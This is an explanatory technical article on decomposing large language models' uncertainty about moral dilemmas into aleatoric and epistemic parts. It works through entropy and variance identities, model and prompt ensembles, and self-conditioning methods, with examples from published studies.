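# Splitting a language model's moral uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts

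## What does it mean to split a model's moral uncertainty in two?

Uncertainty decomposition is a statistical procedure that divides the variation in a model's answers into two parts. The aleatoric part comes from the question or the data and would remain however much the model learned, while the epistemic part comes from what the model does not know. Machine-learning researchers use the procedure on tasks with checkable answers, such as naming the object in a photograph, and some now apply it to the moral judgments of large language models.

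Suppose a terminally ill woman in constant pain asks her grown child to help her end her life. Someone asks a language model whether the child may do so, in a hundred separate conversations, and gets "permissible" fifty times and "impermissible" fifty times. The model may give the two answers equal weight every time. Or it may answer some wordings with a firm yes and others with a firm no, and the hundred runs happened to include equal numbers of both. The answer may also depend on a detail the question omits, such as whether the law allows assisted suicide. An even split can also come from the scoring method. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a version of this dilemma to 28 models and entered a probability of 0.5 where a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in one question format.

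Most models in that survey were highly uncertain on the 680 dilemmas that had no obvious answer, but four of the more capable ones strongly preferred to refuse in the assisted-suicide case. Evenly split answers have since become rarer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the same dilemmas and found that 19 leaned towards the option that keeps the moral rule, and that newer releases from most companies leaned further. But uneven splits raise the same difficulty, because when a model answers "permissible" 75% of the time, it is still unclear where the other 25% comes from.

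### From answers to a verdict distribution

Any split starts with a verdict distribution, the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a moral question. Researchers obtain this distribution in two ways.

The direct way is to read it from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes, each with two outcomes labelled Case 1 and Case 2. They began the model's reply with the word "Case", so that the next token would almost certainly be "1" or "2", and turned the two logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

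P(1) = exp(l₁) / [exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)]

Here l₁ and l₂ are the logits of the two tokens. Across models, the two together held about 98% of the probability, so ignoring the other tokens lost little.

The other way is to sample many replies and count how often the model chooses each action. This suits models whose owners do not disclose token probabilities, and answers that are whole sentences. Scherrer and colleagues wrote each dilemma in six forms (three question templates, each with the two actions in either order), drew ten replies per form for the harder dilemmas, and matched each reply to an action. The observed shares are subject to sampling error. If the true probability is one half, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 60 independent replies and about 16 with ten.

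Both methods depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies the softmax. With two possible answers, only the gap between their logits matters:

P(1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(l₁ − l₂)/T)]

Suppose the gap is 1 in favour of "permissible". The model then gives that answer 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Only a gap of exactly zero gives an even split at every temperature. The share of "permissible" answers therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and Sauter and Schirmer did the same. In longer replies, temperature acts on every token, so this simple formula no longer gives its effect on the final verdict.

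### Entropy and the two terms

To say how uncertain a verdict distribution is, researchers usually compute its entropy, a measure of spread from Claude Shannon's information theory. For two possible answers, with probability p for "permissible", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured here in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even split between two answers. It changes slowly near an even split and quickly near certainty, so a split of 80 to 20 still has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while a split of 90 to 10 has 0.47. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely, so a model that answers "permissible" 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that answers it 10% of the time. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes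 the whole distribution, from confidence, which applies to one answer.

A single distribution has only one entropy, which can't be split into two parts on its own. The researcher therefore needs several distributions for the same question, and gets them by changing something between runs, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the wording of the question. Whatever changes is called the varied factor, and the set of runs is called an ensemble.

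Suppose there are M equally weighted runs. Let pᵢ be the probability of "permissible" in run i, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. We can then define three quantities.

- Total uncertainty is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged distribution. It measures how unpredictable the verdict is to someone who does not know which run produced it.
- The within-run term is the average of the separate entropies, (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ). It measures how unpredictable the verdict remains once the run is known.
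- The between-run term is total uncertainty minus the within-run term.

The identity "total = within-run + between-run" thus holds by definition. What needs showing is that the between-run term measures something, and that it can never be negative. Write pᵢ(v) for the probability of verdict v in run i, and p̄(v) for its average over the runs. Total uncertainty is −Σᵥ p̄(v) log₂ p̄(v). Since p̄(v) is the average of the pᵢ(v), this equals −(1/M) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ p̄(v). Subtracting the within-run term leaves

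(1/M) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ [pᵢ(v) / p̄(v)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The between-run term therefore measures how far the runs are, on average, from their mean. It also equals the mutual information between the verdict and the varied factor, which is the average number of bits one learns about the verdict from being told which run it came from.

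Three ensembles of four runs show what the split adds to the bare figure of 50%.

| Probability of "permissible" in each run | Total uncertainty | Within-run term | Between-run term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 | 0.531 |

In each of these ensembles, half of the pooled answers are "permissible". In the first, every run is equally likely to give either verdict, so knowing the run doesn't help predict the answer. In the second, each run always gives the same answer but the runs disagree with one another, so knowing the run is enough to predict the answer. In the third, which mixes the two patterns, each run strongly favors one verdict, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, but the runs differ on which verdict they favor.

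Changing the temperature can shift uncertainty between the aleatoric and epistemic parts, even though it doesn't change what the model has learned. If the third ensemble's probabilities come directly from two logits at T = 1, halving the temperature turns 0.9 into 0.988 and 0.1 into 0.012. The total is still 1 bit, but 0.095 bits are now aleatoric and 0.905 epistemic. Doubling the temperature from T = 1 gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with 0.811 bits aleatoric and 0.189 epistemic.

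### Where the two names come from

"Aleatoric" derives from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) traces the terms to philosophical papers of the 17th century. In the standard modern account, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would resolve it, while uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, because no amount of study will improve on 50%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same test to language models, noting that neither more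 context nor more training data would improve a model's forecast for a fair coin, whereas more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show why a single probability cannot separate the two kinds. The best forecast for the next toss is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The identity distinguishes the two cases if the possible biases take the place of the runs. The fair coin has an average entropy of 1 bit and a between-run term of 0. For the unknown coin, the average entropy over all biases is 0.721 bits and the between-run term is the remaining 0.279. As tosses accumulate, the range of plausible biases narrows and the between-run term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the entropy of a toss at the coin's actual bias.

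The usual labels come from the classic setting, where the varied factor is the model's weights and each plausible set of weights is a hypothesis that the training data have not ruled out. Fixing the weights removes the doubt about which hypothesis is right, so researchers call the remaining uncertainty, the within-run term, aleatoric. The between-run term measures how much the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ. More data would eliminate some hypotheses and bring the rest closer together, so researchers call this term epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit this way of measuring the two to Depeweg and colleagues, who published it in 2018. It is still used for language models, for example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), which states the same identity with the same two labels.

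The identity is arithmetic and holds for any list of probabilities, whatever the question and whatever varied between the runs. The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are an interpretation that relies on the account of hypotheses and data, and critics dispute them even there. When something else varies, the between-run term has a different meaning. Scherrer and colleagues vary the wording. They report the average entropy with the wording held fixed and a score for consistency across wordings. From their definitions, the total entropy is that average plus one minus the consistency score, so the between-run term measures sensitivity to phrasing. Kwon and colleagues average over scenarios. If a model always spares the larger group, and the larger group is in Case 1 half of the time, the between-run term is a full bit because the model's choice depends on the scenario, as it should, and not because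 the model is ignorant.

### Contestedness and indecision

Contestedness is how far people disagree with one another about a moral question, and the usual evidence for it is a survey. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) computes the share of "acceptable" verdicts among all the human judgments collected on a dilemma. A question is contested if that share is near one half and settled if it is near 0 or 1. The study then prompts a model as many times as there were human judgments, computes the same share from its answers, and measures misalignment as the difference between the two shares.

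Indecision is the state of a single judge, human or model, that has not settled on an answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study of choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, distinguishes indecision from disagreement between individuals. A survey that forces a choice can confuse the two. If half of a hundred respondents firmly support an act and half firmly oppose it, 50% will choose it. If all hundred are torn and pick at random, about 50% will still choose it. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated one of their experiments with a third option, flipping a coin, so that respondents could express indecision openly. The certainty that people express when they state a moral view is a different quantity, which *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) separates from the uncertainty in a model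 that analyses those views.

When a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, this could mean that all of them are plausible or that the prediction deserves no trust. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found both readings in the research literature. Some researchers take the probabilities as a forecast of how human annotators would divide, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. Others take them as the model's confidence in its own prediction, which makes it epistemic. Baan and colleagues thought it a mistake to use one distribution for both purposes. Splitting the uncertainty into two numbers can seem to provide a separate number for each.

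*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), which compares language models with nearly 700 human annotators at detecting moral values in texts, describes aleatoric uncertainty as "inherent human disagreement". This disagreement might reach a model through its training data, since Liu and colleagues list contradictory information in that data among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in language models. For example, people disagree about assisted suicide in print, and a model that learns from their writing might partly reflect that disagreement in its distribution of verdicts.

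One possible reading is that the within-run term measures how contested a question is among people, and the between-run term measures how undecided the model is. The ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would then show 0.469 bits of human dispute and 0.531 bits of indecision in the model. A developer who accepted this reading might respond to the human dispute by having the model present both sides, and to the model's indecision by training it further or having it decline to answer.

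## How do ensembles of models and prompts estimate the split?

Whether the between-run term can measure a model's indecision depends on what researchers vary between runs. They may change the model's weights, the wording of the question, the examples in the prompt, or the settings for turning probabilities into text. Many call the term "epistemic" whichever they change.

The methods also need different kinds of access to the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), separates white-box methods, which need the model's weights or token probabilities, from black-box methods, which need only its answers. A researcher who studies a commercial model usually has only the answers, and so has to vary the prompt.

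| What varies between runs | What the researcher needs | Cost | What the between-run term then measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (deep ensemble) | Weights of several separately trained models | A full training per run | How much the outcome of training depends on chance |
| Adapter (a small fine-tuned add-on) | Weights and fine-tuning data | A short fine-tuning per run | How much the outcome of fine-tuning depends on chance |
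| Dropout (units switched off at random) | Weights of a model trained with dropout | One pass per run | Sensitivity to losing random units |
| Nothing (estimate from a single model) | Weights | One forward and one backward pass in all | Sensitivity to small changes in the weights |
| Wording | Answers only | Several replies per run | Dependence on phrasing |
| Examples in the prompt | Answers only | Several replies per run | Dependence on the examples shown |
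| Decoding settings | Control of the settings | Several replies per run | Effect of the researcher's choice of setting |

### Varying the weights

A deep ensemble most closely matches the account of hypotheses and data from which the two terms got their names. The researcher trains the same network several times, each time with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Each network then answers the question and counts as one run. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method as an alternative to Bayesian techniques, which estimate a probability for every possible set of weights.

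Few researchers can afford to build such an ensemble from large language models. One copy of LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB, according to Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*. Five copies would take up 125 GB, and researchers would have to train each one from scratch. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, kept the cost down by training small models and by using model families that developers had already released in versions trained from different random seeds.

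Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such an ensemble misses part of its members' epistemic uncertainty. Networks with the same design and training text also share errors, which produce no disagreement. For example, five copies of a model that ignores the preceding text and always assigns each word its overall frequency in English would make almost identical predictions if trained on plenty of text. The between-run term would be close to zero and nearly all the uncertainty would count as aleatoric, although any ordinary language model predicts far better. They therefore regard disagreement within an ensemble as only part of epistemic uncertainty. In their fits, a tenfold increase in model size lowers this disagreement by 17% to 37%. The shared error falls faster, so disagreement captures a larger share of epistemic uncertainty in larger models, but the exact share depends on an uncertain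 estimate of how predictable text can be.

These measurements concern next-token predictions on web text, but the same difficulty would arise with moral verdicts if every ensemble member had learned the same one-sided view from the same corpus. The members would agree, and the between-run term would not show that a different corpus might have led to a different verdict.

Adapter ensembles avoid retraining the whole model for each member. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the pretrained weights W stay fixed and fine-tuning learns only a correction, αBA, where B and A are narrow matrices and α is a constant. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five adapters on LLaMA-13b for each of six multiple-choice tasks. They initialized B to zero, so every member began as the same pretrained model, and A to random values, which made the members diverge during training. Each adapter had about 6 million trainable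 weights and took up 30 MB. The large model stays in memory while the software swaps adapters. Averaging the five adapters' predictions usually improved accuracy, and brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequency of correct answers. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applies the entropy identity to such ensembles and takes the mutual information as the epistemic part.

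Adapters on one pretrained model seem to disagree much less than separately trained models do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of shared training by letting models train together up to some point and then continue separately. If s is the fraction of training that the models share, the fraction of disagreement they lose, compared with fully separate models, is roughly

0.857 × s^0.445

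Models that share half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and models that share 90% lose about 82%. Pairs of adapters disagreed two to four times less than models that continued training from the same point with all their weights free to change. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) instead reports more diversity among adapters than in a conventional ensemble, on tasks that include image and sound classification. These results may conflict because the adapters were compared with different models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared adapters with separately pretrained models, and they point out that favourable results in classification come from comparing adapters with fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model.

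In an adapter ensemble, "epistemic" therefore covers the doubt that fine-tuning leaves. If a researcher fine-tuned five adapters on a collection of moral judgments, all five would share whatever the model had learned about morality in pretraining.

Dropout requires only one trained model. It switches off random units of the network at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If it stays on, each pass through the network gives a slightly different answer, and the passes can serve as runs. Kwon and colleagues used dropout this way on their driverless-car dilemmas. The method works for models trained with dropout, so Wang and colleagues added dropout to the input of an adapter, where it did less well than their adapter ensembles. The size of the between-run term also depends on the fraction of units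 the researcher switches off.

### Estimates from a single model

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, do without separate runs altogether. They split variance instead of entropy. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, which uses the same method, gives a practical reason: for models of this size there is no workable way to estimate the mutual information between answer and weights. With two possible verdicts, the variance identity is

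p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

For the ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The between-run part, 0.16, is 64% of the total, compared with 53% when measured by entropy. The "epistemic share" for the same runs therefore depends on the measure of spread.

The variance of p can be estimated from one model by calculating how much p would change if the weights moved slightly. The gradient, g, lists the rate of change of p with respect to each weight. If the plausible weights scatter around the trained ones with covariance Σ, the variance of p is approximately gᵀΣg. Estimating Σ requires the training data, which developers rarely release, so Grünefeld and colleagues assume that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. The epistemic part is then proportional to ‖g‖², the sum of the squared entries of g, and the aleatoric part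 is p(1 − p).

They tested this assumption on a small text classifier whose training data they had. Uncertainty scores computed under the assumption ranked inputs almost exactly as the full calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Estimates of Σ from texts on a single topic gave lower correlations, from 0.920 to 0.962.

The constant of proportionality remains unknown. It is the same for every question, so the method can rank questions by epistemic uncertainty but cannot show what share of a model's uncertainty is epistemic. The two parts are also linked. When p comes from two logits, the chain rule gives

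‖g‖² = [p(1 − p)]² × ‖gradient of (l₁ − l₂)‖²

The first factor is the square of the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate is therefore about 640 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99, if the logit gap is equally sensitive to the weights at both values. As a result, a dilemma with an even verdict distribution tends to score high on both parts.

On small synthetic problems, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation between 0.44 and 0.99 with a reference calculation that needs much more computation. On language models, Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether the combined estimate was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where several answers seem plausible, and near chance on the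 trivia questions of TriviaQA. They suggest the method is most informative when plausible answers conflict. Moral dilemmas fit that description, but the test can't be repeated on them because they have no answer key.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, replace the ensemble of large models with several small "draft" models trained to imitate a large one. They estimate epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among the drafts plus the distance between the drafts' average prediction and an approximation of the large model's average prediction. On school mathematics problems, this cut the estimation error by up to 37% compared with other methods. The ensemble they tried to match consisted of copies of one 8-billion-weight model with random noise added to the weights. The test therefore measures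 how well small models predict the effect of that noise, not how well they would predict disagreement between separately trained models.

### MoralChoice, an early ensemble of question forms

A prompt ensemble keeps the model's weights fixed and varies how the question is asked. Scherrer and colleagues' 2023 survey appears to be the first to use one for moral questions. The models it tested are now old, but its definitions let anyone estimate the split from a model's answers alone.

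Their dataset, MoralChoice, builds on ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". Each scenario has two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver decides whether to stop for a pedestrian. GPT-4 generated candidates for this set, and three annotators voted on whether each had a clearly preferable action. For the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 examples by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate more, and kept those that passed their review. Annotators marked which rules each action in this set broke but did not say which action they preferred, so the "high ambiguity" label rests on the researchers' judgment.

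The six question forms come from three templates. In one, the model has to answer A or B; in another, it has to repeat its preferred action word for word; and in the third, it has to answer yes or no to whether it prefers one action to the other. Scherrer and colleagues define three quantities for each scenario. Let p_z be the distribution over the two actions under form z, and p̄ the average of these distributions over the six forms.

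- Marginal action entropy is H(p̄), the total uncertainty.
- Average question-form-specific action entropy (QF-E) is the average of H(p_z) over the forms, the within-run term.
- Question-form consistency (QF-C) is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_z from p̄.

The average divergence is the between-run term, which gives the entropy identity with wording as the varied factor:

marginal action entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C)

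The identity requires equal weights for the six forms, which the survey uses. The general definition of marginal action entropy allows unequal weights, and the other two averages would then need the same ones. The survey's test of greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its likeliest next token, offers a check. Replies to a given form no longer vary, QF-E is zero, and the marginal entropy must equal 1 − QF-C. (The appendix equates it with QF-C itself, evidently meaning the inconsistency score that its charts show.)

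On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most of the 28 models put high probability on the action that annotators preferred. Six small models were much less certain, and the split separates them into two groups that total entropy alone would not have distinguished. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 answered each question form fairly firmly but changed their answers with the template and the order of the options. Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models gave similar, spread-out distributions for all six forms. In the extreme case of order sensitivity, a model that always picks the first option would score 0 bits within forms and 1 bit between them, for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

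Models were generally uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4 and two Claude models, had an average marginal entropy of only about 0.7 bits, equivalent to an 80-20 split. The models' consistency scores differed little between the two sets of scenarios, so by the identity, the extra entropy on ambiguous scenarios must have come mainly from within the forms. This gives some support for reading the within-run term as a response to ambiguity, at least as the researchers understood it.

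Small differences in consistency may be sampling noise, because the survey drew only ten replies per form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the others. If a model chooses between two actions with equal probability on every form, its true between-run term is zero. But its replies to each form usually won't split evenly, so the estimated entropy within each form comes out too low and the forms seem to differ. The estimated between-run term would average about 0.06 bits with ten replies per form and 0.14 with five. The mix of templates also affects the within-run term, because most models were more uncertain with the yes-or-no template than with the others. Scherrer and colleagues leave that mix to the analyst's judgment.

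The survey also allows an ensemble that varies the model itself. On the high-ambiguity scenarios, the action probabilities of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated with one another at 0.75 or more. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster, which contained all the open-source models in the comparison and two models from AI21 Labs. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences produced the agreement among the first four. If so, a between-model term would partly measure differences in how companies train their models, and more data about the dilemmas would not remove those differences.

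### How much uncertainty comes from wording?

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, used paraphrases instead of fixed templates and called the variation between them epistemic. For each factual question, they generated several paraphrases and drew several replies to each. They turned every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "USA" and "the United States" end up close together. They then split the total variance of the embeddings into a part between paraphrases and a part among replies to the same paraphrase.

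With only a few replies per paraphrase, the averages for different paraphrases will differ by chance even if wording has no effect, so the share between paraphrases includes chance differences as well as any effect of wording. For a model that is insensitive to wording, Cox and colleagues give a baseline of 1 divided by the number of replies per paraphrase. They compared the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model, which was trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which was also fine-tuned on human feedback.

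With two paraphrases and six replies to each, the baseline is 16.7%. On TriviaQA, the measured share was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the shares were 25.5% and 32.1%. With six paraphrases and two replies to each, all four shares were between 52.8% and 54.6%, but the baseline was then 50%, so these shares don't show that wording causes half of the uncertainty. The shares exceeded the baseline by 9 to 21 percentage points in the first design and by 3 to 5 in the second.

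To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the between-paraphrase variance and twice that constant to the total. A question whose twelve replies are identical therefore gets a share of exactly 50%, although there is no uncertainty to divide. If the averages include such questions, they overstate the role of wording in the design with six replies. Including them could also explain some of the gap between the two models, since fine-tuning on human feedback tends to make replies more uniform.

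Error prediction provides better evidence that wording matters. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, Cox and colleagues compared twelve replies to one wording with three replies to each of four paraphrases. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.835 with the single wording and 0.874 with the paraphrases. Paraphrasing also helped the Llama 2 chat model but made little difference to the base model, which suggests that the chat model's confidence depends more on the prompt's exact wording.

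It is usually easy to tell whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning of a factual question, but harder with a moral question. "May she help her mother die?" and "May she kill her mother?" could describe the same act, but people disagree about whether the two questions mean the same thing. If a model answers them differently, the between-run term rises, and someone must still judge whether the model failed to recognise a paraphrase or responded to a real difference.

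### Varying the examples or the decoding settings

Researchers can also vary the worked examples that come before the question. For a comparison in their adapter study, Wang and colleagues drew three random question-and-answer pairs ten times and averaged the results. If each draw counts as a run, the between-run term measures how far the verdict depends on the examples. Ou and colleagues say such methods use few resources and require neither training nor access to the weights. In moral questions, however, the examples may set the standard as well as illustrate the task. Three examples in which lying is judged wrong may lead a model to judge a white lie wrong too, and that may be a correct reading of the prompt.

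Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Another is top-k sampling, which considers only the k most likely tokens. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) used five settings with four models to write 100,000 stories from 500 prompts. They scored how much the stories for each prompt differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They represented each model by a credal set, which is a set of plausible distributions, and drew it as the region enclosing the model's scores. The variance between settings, which they call epistemic, made up 39.4% of the total for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 72.0% for Gemma-2B.

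These percentages have little bearing on moral verdicts because they describe the diversity of stories. The "aleatoric" remainder is the variation in that diversity from one prompt to another. Variation between settings also doesn't seem epistemic, since the researcher chooses the settings and more training data would not make top-k sampling and a high temperature behave alike.

Temperature shows the problem most clearly. In the earlier example, a logit gap of 1 gave "permissible" a probability of 88%, 73% or 62% at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. If a researcher treats these as three runs, the between-run term is 0.045 bits, even though the weights and the question are the same in all three. When a verdict is read directly from two logits, changing the temperature also keeps its probability on the same side of 50%. The between-run term therefore cannot exceed about 0.32 bits with any number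 of temperatures, whereas an ensemble of wordings can reach a full bit.

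## What can be learned by showing the model its own earlier answers?

In each ensemble described so far, the researcher chooses what varies, and that choice determines what the between-run term measures. Self-conditioning seems to avoid this choice. The researcher asks a question, puts the model's answer into the prompt, asks the question again and records how much the probabilities change.

### Why an earlier answer can carry information

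The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias from the earlier example both start with a 50% chance of heads. After each coin lands tails once, the fair coin's chance of heads is still 50%, but the other coin's falls to one third because the tail is evidence of a bias towards tails.

If a model's verdicts are independent draws from a distribution it is sure of, seeing an earlier verdict gives it no reason to change the next one. But the model should update if it is unsure which of several distributions is right, because the earlier verdict is then evidence for some of them over others.

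Take the ensemble at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 again, and suppose that two answers come from the same run but nobody knows which run it is. The probability of "yes" starts at 0.5. After one "no", Bayes' rule puts 90% of the weight on the two runs at 0.1, and the probability that the next answer is "yes" becomes

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The entropy of the next answer falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits whether the first answer is "yes" or "no". The two answers therefore share 0.32 bits of mutual information, which is less than the between-run term of 0.531 bits.

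It can never be more. Write R for the run, Y₁ for the earlier answer and Y₂ for the next one. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways of adding up what R and Y₁ together reveal about Y₂:

I(Y₂; R) + I(Y₂; Y₁ | R) = I(Y₂; Y₁) + I(Y₂; R | Y₁)

On the left, I(Y₂; Y₁ | R) is zero because the answers are independent once the run is known, and on the right, I(Y₂; R | Y₁) cannot be negative. So I(Y₂; Y₁), the information that successive answers share, is at most I(Y₂; R), the between-run term. The gap of 0.211 bits in the example is how much someone who had already seen the first answer would still learn about the second from knowing the run.

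Showing more answers narrows the gap. Two earlier answers share 0.411 bits with the next one, three share 0.471, and the figure approaches 0.531 as the list grows. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) bases its account on this limit, treating epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty about a source that unlimited answers from it would remove.

If uncertainty is measured with variance instead of entropy, there is no gap. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the covariance of two answers from the same run is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which equals the between-run variance of this ensemble.

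### Measuring it in a language model

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, credit a version of this measurement to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who published it in 2024. The researcher samples several answers, appends each in turn to the original prompt and asks again. Answers with the same meaning go into one cluster. Multiplying the probability of an earlier answer by the probability of the next one, given that prompt, produces a joint distribution:

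P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁ in the prompt)

The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this joint distribution from the one the answers would have if they were independent. Small smoothing constants keep the estimate stable when some combinations of answers never occur in the sample.

Kang and colleagues classify the method as needing only the model's answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts it to computer programs, uses the model's probabilities instead, because giving every sampled program equal weight would not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no moral question, counting replies would also work, but small samples exaggerate the result. With 20 pairs of answers, an evenly split model that ignores its earlier answer would appear to have about 0.04 bits of shared information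 between answers on average, when the correct figure is zero.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* highlights this kind of iterative prompting as useful for questions with several good answers. That makes it attractive for moral dilemmas, provided the model reacts to earlier answers as the probability argument requires.

### Training a model to use a second answer

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train models to react this way. Their training data contain two independent answers to each question, such as the labels two randomly chosen people gave to one photograph. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question plus the first answer. Seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second only if the model has not already learned how answers to that question are distributed.

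After training, the researcher gives the model its own answer y as if an expert had given it, and computes

V(y) = P(y) × [P(y | y) − P(y)]

For the example ensemble, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which again equals the between-run variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that V(y) equals the average squared error of the model's probability for y if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that pairs of answers to which it gives a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time.

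The researchers tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people each had labelled. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so that images people find ambiguous could be separated from images the model had not learned to recognise. The better pair-trained model estimated its average squared error at 0.054, close to the actual 0.052. An ensemble of eight separately trained networks estimated 0.014 when its error was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the pair-trained model estimated 0.153 against an actual 0.150, while the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 even though its error rose to 0.148. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles of language models.

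The two answers must be independent. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical predictions and proves that it fails if the training data contain one answer written twice. The model then learns that the second answer always repeats the first, so the covariance equals the total variance. In the example, the covariance would be 0.25 instead of 0.16, and all the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

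The text that ordinary language models learn from seldom contains two independent verdicts on the same dilemma. When a document states a moral view twice, the same writer usually holds it throughout. A model has therefore probably learned to treat a second verdict more like a repeat of the first than an independent judgment, and may follow an earlier verdict more than it should.

Even training on independent pairs doesn't guarantee calibration. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π, and found that it sometimes became less likely to give an answer after seeing it, which a calibrated model never does. The worst cases tended to follow malformed answers. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also points out that a check on averages can miss errors. Suppose a model gives many events a probability of 50%, and they occur 60% of the time where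 it reports little epistemic uncertainty and 40% of the time where it reports a lot. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, although the forecasts for each group are off by 10 percentage points.

### Auxiliary questions and imagined answers

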